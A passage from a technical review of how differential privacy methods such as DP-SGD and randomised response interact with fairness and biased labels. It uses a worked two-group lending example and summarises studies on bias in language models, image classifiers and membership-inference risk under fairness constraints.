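| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.019 | 0.035 | 0.016 |
| Private, ε = 3 | 0.068 | 0.120 | 0.052 |
| Private, ε = 10 | 0.052 | 0.131 | 0.079 |
| Private, ε = 20 | 0.081 | 0.167 | 0.087 |

The toxicity gap is three to five times as large after private fine-tuning as after ordinary fine-tuning. But it grows as ε rises and protection weakens, whereas we would expect it to shrink if privacy noise were the cause. The toxicity figures also differ from the overall trend the researchers report across all their measures of gender bias, which is uneven but generally downward as ε rises.

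A second test measured how often the model finds a stereotyped sentence more probable than its counter-stereotypical counterpart. The share was 60.2% before fine-tuning and 57.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. After private fine-tuning, it was 60.1% at ε = 3, 58.4% at ε = 10 and 58.2% at ε = 20. On this test, private fine-tuning reduced the model's preference for stereotyped sentences, but by less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

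The toxicity test compares outputs that should not depend on gender, and the sentence test relies on people's judgements of what counts as a stereotype. Neither test uses a label about a person that could be wrong.

Srivastava and colleagues trace the effect to rarer associations. Text with many female words produced larger gradients than text with many male words, and private training widened the difference. To reduce the bias, they added copies of training sentences with the gendered words swapped, using a list of 124 word pairs. Privacy added less bias as they augmented more of the data, though the correlation was strong for the balance of male and female words (−0.97) and weak for sentiment (−0.28). In a separate test at ε = 50, toxicity bias was 0.027 without privacy and 0.098 with it. Augmentation reversed about half of that increase, lowering the bias to 0.065.

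An equivalent remedy in the two-group example is to copy every record and change only the group in the copy. The qualified people in each group then have 85 positive labels and 15 negative ones, a margin of 70. Each person now appears twice, so the private counting rule needs twice the noise. At ε = 0.1, the chance of refusal goes from 0.3% in A and 6.8% in B to 1.5% in both. A lender could reduce it to 0.05% by ignoring group membership and counting all qualified people together, which gives the same margin of 70 with the original noise. Both methods use A's accurate labels to outweigh B's wrong ones, so they work only if a feature means the same thing in both groups.

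### A planted bias in photographs

Hassanpour, Zarei and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Generalization Techniques*, used CIFAR-10S, a version of a standard set of small photographs in which some classes appear mostly in colour and others mostly in grey. A model can exploit this association and then misclassify the exceptions. The bias is planted in the features. The class labels are correct, and the researchers scored the models against them.

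With basic training, the model bias score was 0.01 without privacy and 0.04 with privacy at ε = 8. Hassanpour and colleagues then added techniques that help models generalise, such as larger batches for private training and averaging the parameters over many steps. On the unbiased photographs, these techniques raised the accuracy of private training from 49% to 81%. On the biased photographs, they raised the model bias score to 0.09 without privacy and 0.15 with it.

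The private models were more biased in both comparisons, but the training techniques had a larger effect on bias than privacy did. Using these techniques to improve a private model's accuracy would also have made it more biased. They had the same effect on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with real imbalances between men and women. Removing the training images most exposed to privacy attacks also increased bias, with or without private training. A plausible reason is that these images included many of the exceptions to the planted association.

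### When tuning shrinks the gaps

Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy*, Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) argue that earlier studies had put private training at a disadvantage by reusing settings chosen for ordinary training. They compared three models on each of five data sets: the best ordinary model, the same design trained with DP-SGD, and a model whose architecture and settings they selected under DP-SGD. They selected models for overall performance, without regard to fairness. The table gives the largest equalised-odds gap between any two groups defined by race and sex.

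| Recorded label | Ordinary | Private, same settings | Private, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, census survey | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Income, census survey | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Passing the bar exam | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Income, Adult data | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Rearrest, COMPAS data | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

The researchers also measured gaps in positive decisions, precision and ranking quality. Of all 20 average gaps, 15 were smaller in the tuned private model than in the ordinary one, and the gap in positive decisions shrank on all five data sets. The tuned models lost little overall performance, except on the bar exam data. This is good evidence that private training need not widen gaps. It also suggests that the settings can matter more than the noise, because the tuned models had a stricter privacy guarantee (ε = 5) than the untuned ones (ε = 27).

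The tuned models' full privacy loss is much higher than ε = 5, however, because trying out settings on the same data adds to it. The researchers estimate a total of ε = 27, which means one person's record could change the probability of a result by a factor of more than 500 billion.

Another weakness is that the largest gap between any two groups can depend on very few people. The smallest group in the Adult test data has 42 members, of whom only some earn more than $50,000. The tuned model's largest gap on this data was 0.8000 in all ten training runs, which suggests that the same few people determined it each time.

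Every label in the table is a recorded outcome. The COMPAS label is rearrest, so the gap in predicting actual reoffending could have widened or narrowed.

### Measures that disagree

*Private and Fair Machine Learning* tests how far the result generalises. The study uses six data sets, trains tuned and untuned private models at the same ε of 5 per training run, and compares two groups at a time rather than many small ones. For the smaller tabular data sets, the researchers tried all 384 combinations of settings. Tuning under DP-SGD could balance performance and fairness better than reusing settings from ordinary training, but it did not reliably remove the disparities.

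The researchers also re-examined the earlier results and found that the untuned private model had a significantly larger gap in ranking quality than the ordinary model in only two of the five data sets. In the other three, there was no significant extra gap for tuning to remove. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* also cautions that the benefits of DPSGD-Global-Adapt, a variant that scales gradients together to preserve their average direction, may not hold when the settings change.

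Part of the conflict comes from the choice of measure. On the Adult data, private training widened the gap in accuracy between women and men but not the gap in ranking quality, which is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. In the two-group example, if noise lowers the estimate for B's qualified people from 70% to 40% while unqualified people stay near 0, the model's ranking quality within B is still perfect. But a lender with a cut-off of 50% now refuses all 50 qualified people. For applicants, the relevant measure is the one that reflects the lender's actual cut-off. Like the earlier study, this one scores models against the labels in the data.

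### A limit on the change in fairness

*Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (Mangold, Perrot and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on how much private training can change the common fairness measures.

A model's confidence margin is the difference between its score for a person's label and its best score for any other label. A small change in the model's parameters can alter a decision only if the margin is small. So the difference in a group's accuracy between two models is at most the distance between their parameters multiplied by an average of L/|margin|, where L is how fast the margin can change with the parameters.

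Equal opportunity, equalised odds and demographic parity can all be written as combinations of such accuracies, each measured within a subgroup. The same kind of limit therefore applies to them, with a constant χ obtained by adding up the averages.

Finally, the noise moves the parameters by a limited distance. For output perturbation, this gives

change in fairness ≤ χ × Λ × √(32 × p × ln(1.25/δ) × ln(2/ζ)) / (μ × n × ε)

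Here n is the number of records and p the number of parameters. Λ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change, μ is a lower limit on its curvature, and ζ is the chance that the bound fails. DP-SGD has the same rate, (√p)/n, apart from logarithmic factors. Yao and Juarez mistakenly give the rate as √(p/n), which makes the result look much weaker. With a hundred times more data, the bound falls to a hundredth of its size, but at the rate they give it would fall only to a tenth.

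Mangold and colleagues calculated the bound for logistic regression at ε = 1. With 99% probability, the average change in equalised odds is at most 0.098 with 182,339 celebrity photographs and at most 0.0026 with 1,498,050 census records. At ε = 0.1, the bound for the photographs would be about 0.98, which would rule out almost no possible change. The changes in their simulations were considerably smaller than the bound.

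The theorem assumes a strongly convex loss, so it does not cover the neural networks in the experiments above. It also limits only how much the private model's fairness can differ from the ordinary model's, so if the ordinary model is very unfair, a private model close to it will be very unfair too.

The published figures use the data sets' own labels, but the proof does not require the training labels to be correct. With two classes, the size of a margin is the same whichever label is right. The proof therefore also bounds the change in the true fairness gaps, provided that the averages in χ are taken over people grouped by their true labels. For a convex model and a very large data set, private training cannot greatly increase or reduce the harm from biased labels.

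A lender can't calculate that version of χ without true labels. Label bias also weakens the bound by shrinking a group's margins. As B's flip rate approaches one half, the margins of its qualified people approach zero, and the bound becomes useless for them.

### A language model trained privately from the start

Srivastava and colleagues applied privacy only to the last stage of training. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) examines VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained with DP-SGD from the beginning, at ε = 2, and compares it with two ordinary models from the Gemma series. The table shows how often each model assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped version of a sentence, so 50% means no preference.

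| Test | VaultGemma, 1B, private | Gemma 3, 1B | Gemma 2, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, word in a sentence | 62.6% | 64.4% | 66.6% |
| StereoSet, following sentence | 52.0% | 54.1% | 57.6% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 58.0% | 63.0% | 64.3% |
| WinoBias, stereotype useful | 50.3% | 58.8% | 62.1% |
| WinoBias, grammar sufficient | 61.6% | 61.4% | 61.9% |

The private model was less biased toward stereotypes in four of the five tests. The difference was largest in the WinoBias sentences where a model needs associations between gender and occupation to interpret a pronoun, and it disappeared in those where grammar determines what the pronoun refers to. Tenorio and colleagues suggest that clipping and noise weaken the associations a model learns from frequent word combinations.

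That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of privacy. Gemma 3 belongs to a different generation, and Gemma 2 has twice as many parameters. The private model was also slightly worse at preferring meaningful sentences to unrelated ones in the StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs tests. A weaker language model may have learned fewer associations of every kind, including stereotypes.

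The advantage did not carry over consistently to text the models wrote. On one set of prompts, VaultGemma had the smallest gap in how favourably it described men and women, at 0.75 points compared with 5.36 and 3.98 for the other two models. On another set, it had the largest gap, at 2.35 points compared with 0.90 and 1.96, but its text was the least toxic of the three.

The classification and question-answering tests provide very weak evidence about bias. On COMPAS, the models predicted the same outcome for everyone. On multiple-choice questions with three options, VaultGemma answered 31% to 36% correctly, close to the 33% expected by chance. A model that answers at random will show almost no bias on such a test, whatever associations it has learned. The sentence tests rely on people's judgements about stereotypes, the text tests on automatic classifiers, and the classification tests on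 recorded outcomes.

### Why the results conflict

Yao and Juarez reviewed 20 studies and sorted the suspected causes of group disparities under private training into ten factors, from the choice of private algorithm to the population the data came from. They concluded that private training widens a gap only when there is noise, which every private method needs, and probably only when the data set is also small and the groups' members lie at different distances from the decision boundary.

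This explains much of the disagreement. The rare digit had 500 examples, while Mangold and colleagues' calculation used 1.5 million census records and a model with few parameters. The review also cites a study of nearly 200,000 medical images in which private training caused no significant disparity.

Unequal group sizes matter less than the first experiments suggested. In one study, private training widened the accuracy gap between women and men even with 14,000 people in each group. In another, on detecting smiles, the gap grew substantially only when one group was 999 times larger than the other. Methods that don't use clipping can also widen gaps.

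Yao and Juarez conclude that a small data set and unequal distances are together probably sufficient. This doesn't follow, because two conditions can each be necessary without being jointly sufficient. Results on COMPAS also cast doubt on the claim. It was the smallest data set in Santana de Oliveira and colleagues' study, with about 5,000 training records, yet its equalised-odds gap shrank in both private models. The gap probably shrank in the untuned model because performance fell almost to the level of guessing, which treats every group equally badly. That doesn't explain the smaller gap in the tuned model, which performed nearly as well as the ordinary one.

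The ten factors do not include label error. The closest is data quality, but the review found only one study of it, mainly about image quality, and considered the evidence inconclusive. Label bias can still produce both conditions that Yao and Juarez think necessary. In the two-group example, wrong labels moved B's qualified people nearer to the boundary and left them as exposed to noise as a smaller group would be. Groups of equal size and merit can therefore differ in both respects because of their labels alone.

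### Flip rates and privacy together

None of these experiments varies both ε and each group's label-flip rate, then scores the models on true labels. The claim that privacy amplifies label bias therefore rests on derivations and on related evidence from rare classes, stereotyped text and planted associations.

A direct test would not be difficult. Wang and colleagues flipped 30% of women's labels in the Adult data and tested their models against the original labels. A researcher could repeat this with several flip rates, training each model at several values of ε. The private counting rule roughly predicts the pattern. The table shows the chance that a lender refuses B's 50 qualified people.

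| Flip rate in B | No privacy | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | practically 0% | 0.3% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 0% | practically 0% | 0.9% | 15% |
| 0.3 | 0% | practically 0% | 7% | 27% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 0.002% | 18% | 37% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 99.998% | 82% | 63% |
| 0.7 | 100% | practically 100% | 93% | 73% |

Because the effect reverses at flip rates above one half, an experiment's result would depend on which rates it tested. Testing only 0.1 might show almost no interaction, while testing only 0.7 would show that privacy helps. The choice of labels for scoring matters just as much. At a flip rate of 0.7, each time the private rule approves B's qualified people, its accuracy on them falls from 70% to 30% on the recorded labels and rises from 0% to 100% on the true labels.

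## Randomising labels or group membership

In the private methods described so far, the lender holds everyone's original records and adds noise to the gradients or to a final count. It can instead add noise to the records themselves by randomly flipping some entries before training. The effect on people with biased labels depends on whether the lender flips labels or group membership.

### Randomised response and label privacy

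The statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response in 1965, before differential privacy existed, for surveys on sensitive subjects such as income. Each person flips their yes-or-no answer with a known probability ρ before giving it. Nobody else can then be sure of any one person's original answer, but a researcher who knows ρ can estimate how many of the original answers were yes.

For a yes-or-no value, randomised response satisfies ε-differential privacy if

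ρ = 1/(1 + exp(ε))

With this choice, someone whose true answer is yes is exp(ε) times as likely to report yes as someone whose true answer is no, which is the most the definition allows. At ε = 1, ρ is 27%, and at ε = 0.1 it is 47.5%, close to a coin toss.

Researchers call this local differential privacy because each value becomes private before it reaches the organisation that analyses it. In central differential privacy, which includes DP-SGD, the organisation sees the original data and only its output is private.

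Label differential privacy protects each person's label but not their features. *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy* (Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues, 2021) defines it with the usual inequality, except that the two data sets differ only in one person's label. This suits an advertising company that already knows which adverts people saw but not what they bought. The ε in this definition is not directly comparable with that of DP-SGD, which usually limits the effect of adding or removing a whole record.

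### Random flips on top of wrong labels

Suppose the lender in the two-group example applies randomised response to every recorded label. A label that was right becomes wrong with probability ρ, and a label that was wrong becomes right with the same probability. The combined flip rate is e(1 − ρ) + (1 − e)ρ, which gives

1 − 2 × combined flip rate = (1 − 2e) × (1 − 2ρ)

At ε = 1, the factor 1 − 2ρ is 0.46. Among qualified people, the flip rate rises from 0 to 27% in A and from 30% to 41% in B.

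The share of positive labels also rises in B, from 35% to 43%, because B has more negative labels than positive ones to flip. It stays at 50% in A, where flips in the two directions cancel on average. An auditor who compares the two groups therefore sees a gap of 7 points instead of 15, although the lender treats nobody better than before.

The flips can also change decisions. Suppose the lender approves the qualified people in a group if most of their randomised labels are positive. For N qualified people, the expected margin of positive over negative labels, measured in standard deviations, is

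N(1 − 2e)(1 − 2ρ) / (2√(Nρ(1 − ρ)))

At ε = 1, this is 3.7 in A and 1.5 in B. The normal approximation then gives the chance that the majority turns negative and the lender refuses all 50.

| Privacy budget ε | Flip probability ρ | Gap in positive labels | Chance of refusal, qualified in A | Chance of refusal, qualified in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0 | 15 points | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 12% | 11.4 points | practically 0 | 0.04% |
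| 1 | 27% | 6.9 points | 0.01% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 3.7 points | 4% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.7 points | 36% | 44% |

Lowering ε from 2 to 0.5 makes the labels look more equal but the decisions less equal. If 35 of B's 50 labels were wrong instead of 15, the effect would reverse, as it did under the private counting rule, and the lender would approve these people 7% of the time at ε = 1 instead of never.

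Label bias reduces protection against noise more under randomised response than under the counting rule. B's 50 qualified people were as exposed to noise as 20 people with accurate labels under the counting rule, but they are as exposed as 8 under randomised response. The equivalent number is now N(1 − 2e)² because the formula for randomised response depends on the square root of N.

Privacy similarly reduces the amount of usable data. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *On Theoretical Limits of Learning with Label Differential Privacy*, prove that for small ε, local label privacy slows learning about as much as multiplying the number of records by ε² would. Central label privacy has a much smaller effect. Changing one label changes the margin by 2, so a trusted lender who sees the original labels could add Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to the margin. At ε = 1, the lender's chance of refusing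 B's qualified people would be 0.002%, compared with 7% under randomised response.

### Undoing the known flips

The lender chose ρ, so it can correct for it:

recorded share of positives = (randomised share − ρ) / (1 − 2ρ)

In group B this gives (0.43 − 0.27)/0.46, or 35%, which is the share in the biased records. The true share is 50%. The correction removes only the errors that the lender added. Recovering the true share also requires the original flip rate e, which nobody chose and which is usually unknown.

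The correction is also imprecise in small groups. With 100 people in each group and ε = 1, the corrected gap between A and B has a standard error of about 14 points, so an auditor could hardly distinguish a gap of 15 points from none. With 10,000 people in each group, the standard error falls to 1.4 points.

Skipping the correction causes a new problem for fairness constraints. In the original example, the perfect rule satisfied equal opportunity because every recorded positive was truly qualified. After randomisation at ε = 1, 27% of the positive labels in A and 31% of those in B belong to unqualified people. The perfect rule then appears to have a true positive rate of 73% in A and 69% in B, so it fails equal opportunity. Its apparent gap in false positive rates shrinks from 23 points to 9. Correcting for ρ returns the true positive gap to 0 and the false positive gap to 23 points, although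 the 23-point gap is still misleading.

### Flips that favour one label

Ghazi and colleagues improve on randomised response by using a prior, a guess at how likely each label is for a person with given features. If the prior is right, their method keeps the largest expected share of labels unchanged among all methods with the same ε. With two labels, the method reports the likelier label for everyone with the same features if its prior probability is above 1 − ρ. Otherwise it uses ordinary randomised response.

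Like clipping, the method exaggerates whichever label is more common. At ε = 0.5, 1 − ρ is 62%. A prior based on B's records would give its qualified people a 70% chance of a positive label. This exceeds 62%, so the method would label all 50 positive and erase the 15 errors. If 35 of the 50 had negative labels instead, it would label all 50 negative and erase the 15 correct labels.

The prior can come from public data or from the training process, where the developer trains a model on randomised labels from one part of the data and uses its predictions as the prior for the next part. Each label is randomised only once, so ε doesn't grow. But a bias the model learns from the first part will influence how the method randomises the rest.

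Flipping labels can also make decisions fairer. *FairRR* (Zeng, Ward and Cheng, 2024) uses different flip probabilities for each group and label, turning some negatives in the disadvantaged group into positives and some positives in the advantaged group into negatives. Flipping positives and negatives at different rates moves the effective cut-off for approval away from 50%, where equal rates would leave it. For example, if the lender turns a quarter of B's negative labels into positive ones, it will approve anyone in B whose recorded chance of repayment was above 33%. Qualified people in B would then get loans even with 30 wrong labels out of 50, where the recorded chance is 40%.

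This version of randomised response provides no differential privacy, because positive labels in B never change. A negative label in the published data for B must therefore have been negative in the original.

### Randomising group membership

Most of the evidence that local privacy helps fairness comes from experiments that randomise group membership but not labels. Makhlouf and Arcolezi (2024), in *A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy*, analyse one yes-or-no group attribute. They randomise it in the training data, then test the model on people's true groups. They assume the model predicts whichever label is more common among training records with the same features and reported group.

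Randomising moves a share ρ of each group's records into the other group. For people with the same features, the expected margin of positive over negative labels becomes

new margin in B = (1 − ρ) × old margin in B + ρ × old margin in A

and likewise for A. Take the version of the two-group example in which 30 of B's 50 qualified people have wrong labels. The margin among qualified people is 50 in A and −10 in B, so an ordinary model refuses B's. At ε = 1, B's expected margin becomes about +6, and the model approves them. With so few people, random variation still leaves an 8% chance of refusal. On average, the repair works for any ε below 1.6, because A's accurate labels then outweigh B's wrong ones.

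The same mixing can hurt group A. Suppose A has 25 qualified people, all with accurate labels, and B has 75, of whom 60 have wrong labels. The margins are 25 for A and −45 for B. Once ε falls below 0.59, both expected margins are negative and the lender refuses all 100 qualified people. This also removes the disparity, but only by making qualified people in A worse off, without helping anyone in B.

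Makhlouf and Arcolezi prove that, among people with the same features, the disparity in decisions can shrink or stay the same but never reverse. The same holds for the overall disparity if features are unrelated to group membership and the labels don't favour different groups at different feature values. If features are proxies for the group, as a postcode can be for race, the overall disparity can reverse and even grow. In one constructed data set, a 39-point gap in favour of one group became a 46-point gap in favour of the other.

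Their theorem for equal opportunity is less useful than it looks. It assumes "reliable" labels, meaning that people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label in both groups. Both groups then have the same majority label at every feature value, so mixing their records changes no predictions and leaves the disparity as it was. The two-group example violates this assumption, since everyone in A with x = 1 has a positive label but only 70% of those in B do.

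On real data, randomising the group usually reduced disparities. In the COMPAS data, where the label was a low risk score, the gap in positive predictions between Black and other defendants fell from 21 points to 15. In a law school data set, the gap between groups fell from 13 points to 9. Results on a German credit data set were unstable, which the researchers attribute to labels that favour different groups at different feature values.

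### Several attributes and an optimal method

In an earlier study, *(Local) Differential Privacy has NO Disparate Impact on Fairness*, Arcolezi, Makhlouf and Palamidessi (2023) tried seven local privacy methods on three data sets, again leaving the labels unchanged and testing on the original data. On the Adult data, they randomised gender, race, native country and age at once. The gap in positive predictions between men and women fell from 37 points to about 34, and performance dropped by about 1%. Most other fairness measures also improved slightly.

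The title overstates the results. On data about public health insurance in Texas, the accuracy gap between people with and without disabilities grew from 17 points to 30.

The researchers also recommend dividing the privacy budget according to how many values each attribute has. In the Adult data, gender has 2 of the 122 values, so it gets less than 2% of the budget. Even at a total ε of 10, this method would flip gender 46% of the time. That nearly deletes gender from the training data, which probably explains why the improvement persisted at every privacy level they tested.

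Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025), in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, look for the way of randomising group membership that minimises the difference in recorded positive rates between the reported groups for a given ε. With two groups, members of the larger one should toss a fair coin to choose which group to report, and members of the smaller one should report their true group with probability 1 − exp(−ε)/2. For more than two groups, the paper finds the best probabilities numerically.

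In the two-group example at ε = 1, this method shrinks the gap between the reported groups from 15 points to 5.3, compared with 6.9 under ordinary randomised response. Again, this is the gap an auditor would see in the randomised data, and every label is as wrong as before.

Ghoukasian and Asoodeh connect this gap to the fairness of decisions by proving that less unequal data lead to more equal approval rates. The theorem covers classifiers that are equally accurate, approve as many people as have positive labels, and cannot become fairer without losing accuracy. It also requires the two data sets being compared to have the same group sizes. Their own method for two groups never meets the group-size condition when applied to the original data, because the coin tosses always make the larger group look smaller than it is. In the example, 68 people report one group and 132 the other, instead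 of 100 each.

The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem. On the law school data, the method nearly halved the gaps in approval rates and true positive rates between men and women, with accuracy close to that of the ordinary model. On the COMPAS data at ε = 1, it left a gap in approval rates of 24.3 points, compared with 26.8 points for a leading method that adjusts finished predictions, at the same accuracy. Part of the benefit has little to do with privacy, since the method still uses coin tosses for the larger group however large ε becomes.

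### Fairness constraints on private groups

Lenders often need to know applicants' group membership to check for discrimination, even when they aren't allowed to collect it. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2020) gives the example of American credit card companies, which can't ask applicants their race but must show that their decisions don't discriminate. Randomised response would let applicants report their group privately.

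An audit of the reported groups will understate the true disparity. Let m_A be the share of people reported as A who belong to B, and m_B the share of people reported as B who belong to A. If a decision rule doesn't use the reported group,

gap between reported groups = (1 − m_A − m_B) × gap between true groups

Lamy and colleagues use this relation to tighten the constraint. To keep the true gap in approval rates below a limit τ, the lender must keep the gap between the reported groups below τ(1 − m_A − m_B). With two equally large groups and ε = 1, keeping the true gap below 5 points means keeping the reported one below 2.3 points. A lender that applied the 5-point limit to the reported groups could have a true gap of almost 11 points. For equal opportunity, m_A and m_B are calculated only among people with positive labels.

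Lamy and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS data after flipping each person's recorded race with 15% probability, which corresponds to ε = 1.73. The tightened constraint brought the disparity between the true groups close to the intended limit with a small loss of accuracy, whereas the original constraint left it far above the limit. Each result is the average of only three runs.

A limit of zero needs no tightening. Mozannar and colleagues prove that a rule based only on features is exactly fair to the reported groups if and only if it is exactly fair to the true ones. This result does not hold for rules that use the reported group. Suppose A has 80 qualified people, B has 20, and a feature such as neighbourhood reveals who truly belongs to A. At ε = 1, most of the people in each reported group belong to A. A lender could therefore approve half of each reported group while choosing only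 true members of A. It would pass the fairness check despite approving 50 of A's 80 qualified people and none of B's 20.

Mozannar and colleagues therefore first train a model on features alone, with a fairness constraint on the reported groups. They then change some of its decisions at random, using the known ρ to choose probabilities for each reported group that equalise the error rates of the true groups. On the Adult data, this second step reduced discrimination at every privacy level but also reduced accuracy. Precise audits need much more data under strong privacy. The paper's bound on the error in measuring discrimination is 2.5 times as large at ε = 1 as without privacy, and 110 times as large at ε = 0.1.

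*Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extends this kind of correction to many groups and to limits on ratios, such as a rule that one group's approval rate must be at least 80% of another's. The method requires knowing how often members of each group report belonging to each of the other groups. These probabilities are known exactly under randomised response, but a lender that guesses race from surnames has to estimate them.

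Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, study when a lender can safely ignore noise in group membership. They use the method of Hardt and colleagues, which changes some of a finished model's decisions to satisfy equalised odds. The lender chooses the changes using noisy group data but knows the true groups when it makes decisions. The method never increases the gaps in error rates between groups if two conditions hold. Among people with the same true label and group, the model's prediction must be unrelated to errors in reported group. For each true label, the shares of the two groups whose membership is misreported must also add up to at most 100%. If either condition fails, the method can widen the gaps.

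Randomised response meets both conditions, since it flips at random and ρ is below one half. However, the theorem measures the gaps with true labels. In the two-group example, the lender has only recorded labels, and equalising error rates on them created a 23-point gap in false positive rates measured with true labels. With groups randomised at ε = 1, the apparent disparity is smaller, so the lender approves only 11% of A's unqualified people instead of 23%. Randomising group membership halves the harm here because it weakens a harmful constraint. A lender that corrected for ρ would restore the constraint to full strength and bring back the 23-point gap.

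## How fairness constraints change what a model leaks

Randomised response and DP-SGD limit leakage whatever else the developer does. A model trained without them has no such limit, and a fairness constraint can change how much an attacker learns from it by changing what the model memorises. A model has memorised a record if its prediction for that record depends on the record having been in the training data.

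### People whose labels don't fit the pattern

In the two-group example, a model that uses only x and group membership must treat B's 50 qualified people alike, including the 15 with wrong labels. Real records also contain details such as an exact income, a postcode and a date of birth, which together usually single out one person. A flexible model can use these details to fit the 15 wrong labels one by one, but this doesn't help it predict anyone else's label.

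Suppose a model reproduces the recorded label of everyone in its training data and treats anyone else like the majority of people with the same group and x. An attacker has the record of a qualified member of B and wants to know whether it was in the training data. If the recorded label is negative, the model refuses this person if the record was there and approves them if it was not, so the decision reveals the answer. If the label is positive, the model approves the person either way and the attacker can only guess. The attack is therefore always right for the 15 wrongly recorded people and right half the time for the other 185. Its average success rate of 54% makes it look almost harmless.

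A weaker version of this effect appears even when the model memorises no individuals. If the lender publishes its estimate of 70% for B's qualified people, deleting one of the 15 negative records would raise it by 1.4 percentage points, while deleting one of the 35 positive records would lower it by 0.6. Deleting a qualified person from A would not affect this estimate.

Experiments confirm that mislabelled records are unusually exposed. *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025) uses mislabelled photographs to represent the most vulnerable records in a data set. A network's loss on such a photograph differs sharply depending on whether it was trained on that photograph, which makes membership easy to infer. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that auditors of private training often plant mislabelled records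 for the same reason, since these produce large gradients.

This suggests that people with wrong labels may also be the ones whose presence in a data set is easiest to detect. This is an inference, because the experiments used photographs rather than people with biased labels. It should also hold only where most similar records have correct labels. If 35 of B's 50 qualified people have wrong labels, the 15 with correct labels are the ones exposed.

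### A constraint that rewards memorisation

The lender's perfect rule failed equalised odds on the recorded labels because it approved the 15 wrongly recorded people in B. The lender could pass by approving some unqualified people in A, but a flexible model can also pass by memorising the 15 and refusing them. It then makes no recorded errors, so its recorded false positive rate is 0 in both groups. But those 15 qualified people lose their loans and become exposed to membership inference. The fix also fails on new applicants, because the model has not memorised them and still approves everyone with x = 1.

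*On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness* (Chang and Shokri, 2020) measured this kind of effect. Its attack computes the model's loss on a record and guesses that the record was in the training data if the loss is below a threshold. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Earlier attacks used one threshold for all records, but Chang and Shokri set a separate one for each combination of group and label, because typical losses differ between these subgroups. They chose the thresholds that worked best on the actual training data, so their figures estimate what a strong attacker could do.

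The first experiment used 2,500 artificial records, half of them for training. The smallest subgroup, people in the minority group with negative labels, had only about 25 training records, and a neural network classified it worst.

| Smallest subgroup | No constraint | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training data | 47.8% | 81.2% |
| Accuracy on new data | 41.6% | 53.8% |
| Success of the attack | 60.7% | 68.3% |

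Accuracy rose by 33 points on the training data but by 12 on new data, so memorisation accounted for much of the improvement. The attack's success on one record rose from 63% to 93%. Its success against the other three subgroups changed by at most 1.3 points.

Chang and Shokri then varied how poorly the unconstrained network performed on this subgroup. The larger the gap the constraint had to close, the more privacy the subgroup lost. They describe this as greater privacy loss in more biased data, but they created the bias by shifting the subgroup's features, not by changing labels. Wrong labels can also create a gap in measured performance, so the finding may carry over to label bias, but this experiment didn't test that.

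The next table shows their results for decision trees trained on real records. Each row describes the subgroup that the unconstrained model served worst. The gap is the difference in training accuracy between that subgroup and people with the same label in the other group.

| Data set and groups | Share of data | Gap before constraint | Attack success, no constraint | Attack success, equalised odds |
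|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, race | 2.7% | 26.7 points | 71.1% | 81.8% |
| Law school, gender | 2.5% | 3.1 points | 72.4% | 78.8% |
| COMPAS, race | 15.6% | 12.8 points | 61.1% | 64.8% |
| Bank marketing, age | 12.0% | 5.5 points | 61.1% | 64.4% |
| COMPAS, gender | 39.9% | 9.5 points | 56.9% | 59.1% |

The risk rose in every row, and most where the gap was largest. But the second-largest increase came with the smallest gap, which the researchers attribute to that subgroup's small size. In the first row, the constraint raised the subgroup's accuracy from 43% to 54% on the training data but only from 10.8% to 11.8% on new data, so new applicants gained almost nothing from a constraint that reduced the privacy of people in the training data.

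These subgroups are not always the ones that a fairness law is meant to protect. For example, the subgroup in the first row belongs to the racial group that makes up 84% of the data.

### Fairness methods that do not raise the risk

A fairness method's effect on privacy depends on how it achieves fairness. On the artificial data, Chang and Shokri also tried Hardt and colleagues' method of changing a finished model's decisions. The attack's success against the smallest subgroup fell from 64% to 55%. The method equalised the error rates by lowering training accuracy for negatives in the other group from 86% to 48%, not by fitting the subgroup better.

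Enforcing equal opportunity left the risk to the smallest subgroup almost unchanged, at 60.5%. That criterion applies only to people with positive labels, and everyone in this subgroup had a negative one. The 15 wrongly recorded people in B also have negative labels, so equal opportunity does not push a model to memorise them, while equalised odds does.

The effect of fairness constraints on leakage also depends on the type of model. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, July 2026) tested five fairness methods with three membership attacks on six real data sets and an artificial one. The constraint method that Chang and Shokri used generally reduced the risk more than the others on random forests, which combine many decision trees, but it did poorly on single trees and neural networks. Overall accuracy stayed within 1 to 3% under these methods, but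 accuracy for individual subgroups changed by up to 33%.

The smallest subgroups tended to remain the most exposed, whatever the fairness method. Suleymanov and colleagues explain this with an approximation in which one record's effect on the model's score is inversely proportional to the size of its group. It requires groups to have little influence on each other's predictions, as in the two-group example. In that example, deleting a negative record moved the estimate for a group of 50 people by 1.4 points. In a group of 10 with the same mix of labels, it would move the estimate by 7.8 points.

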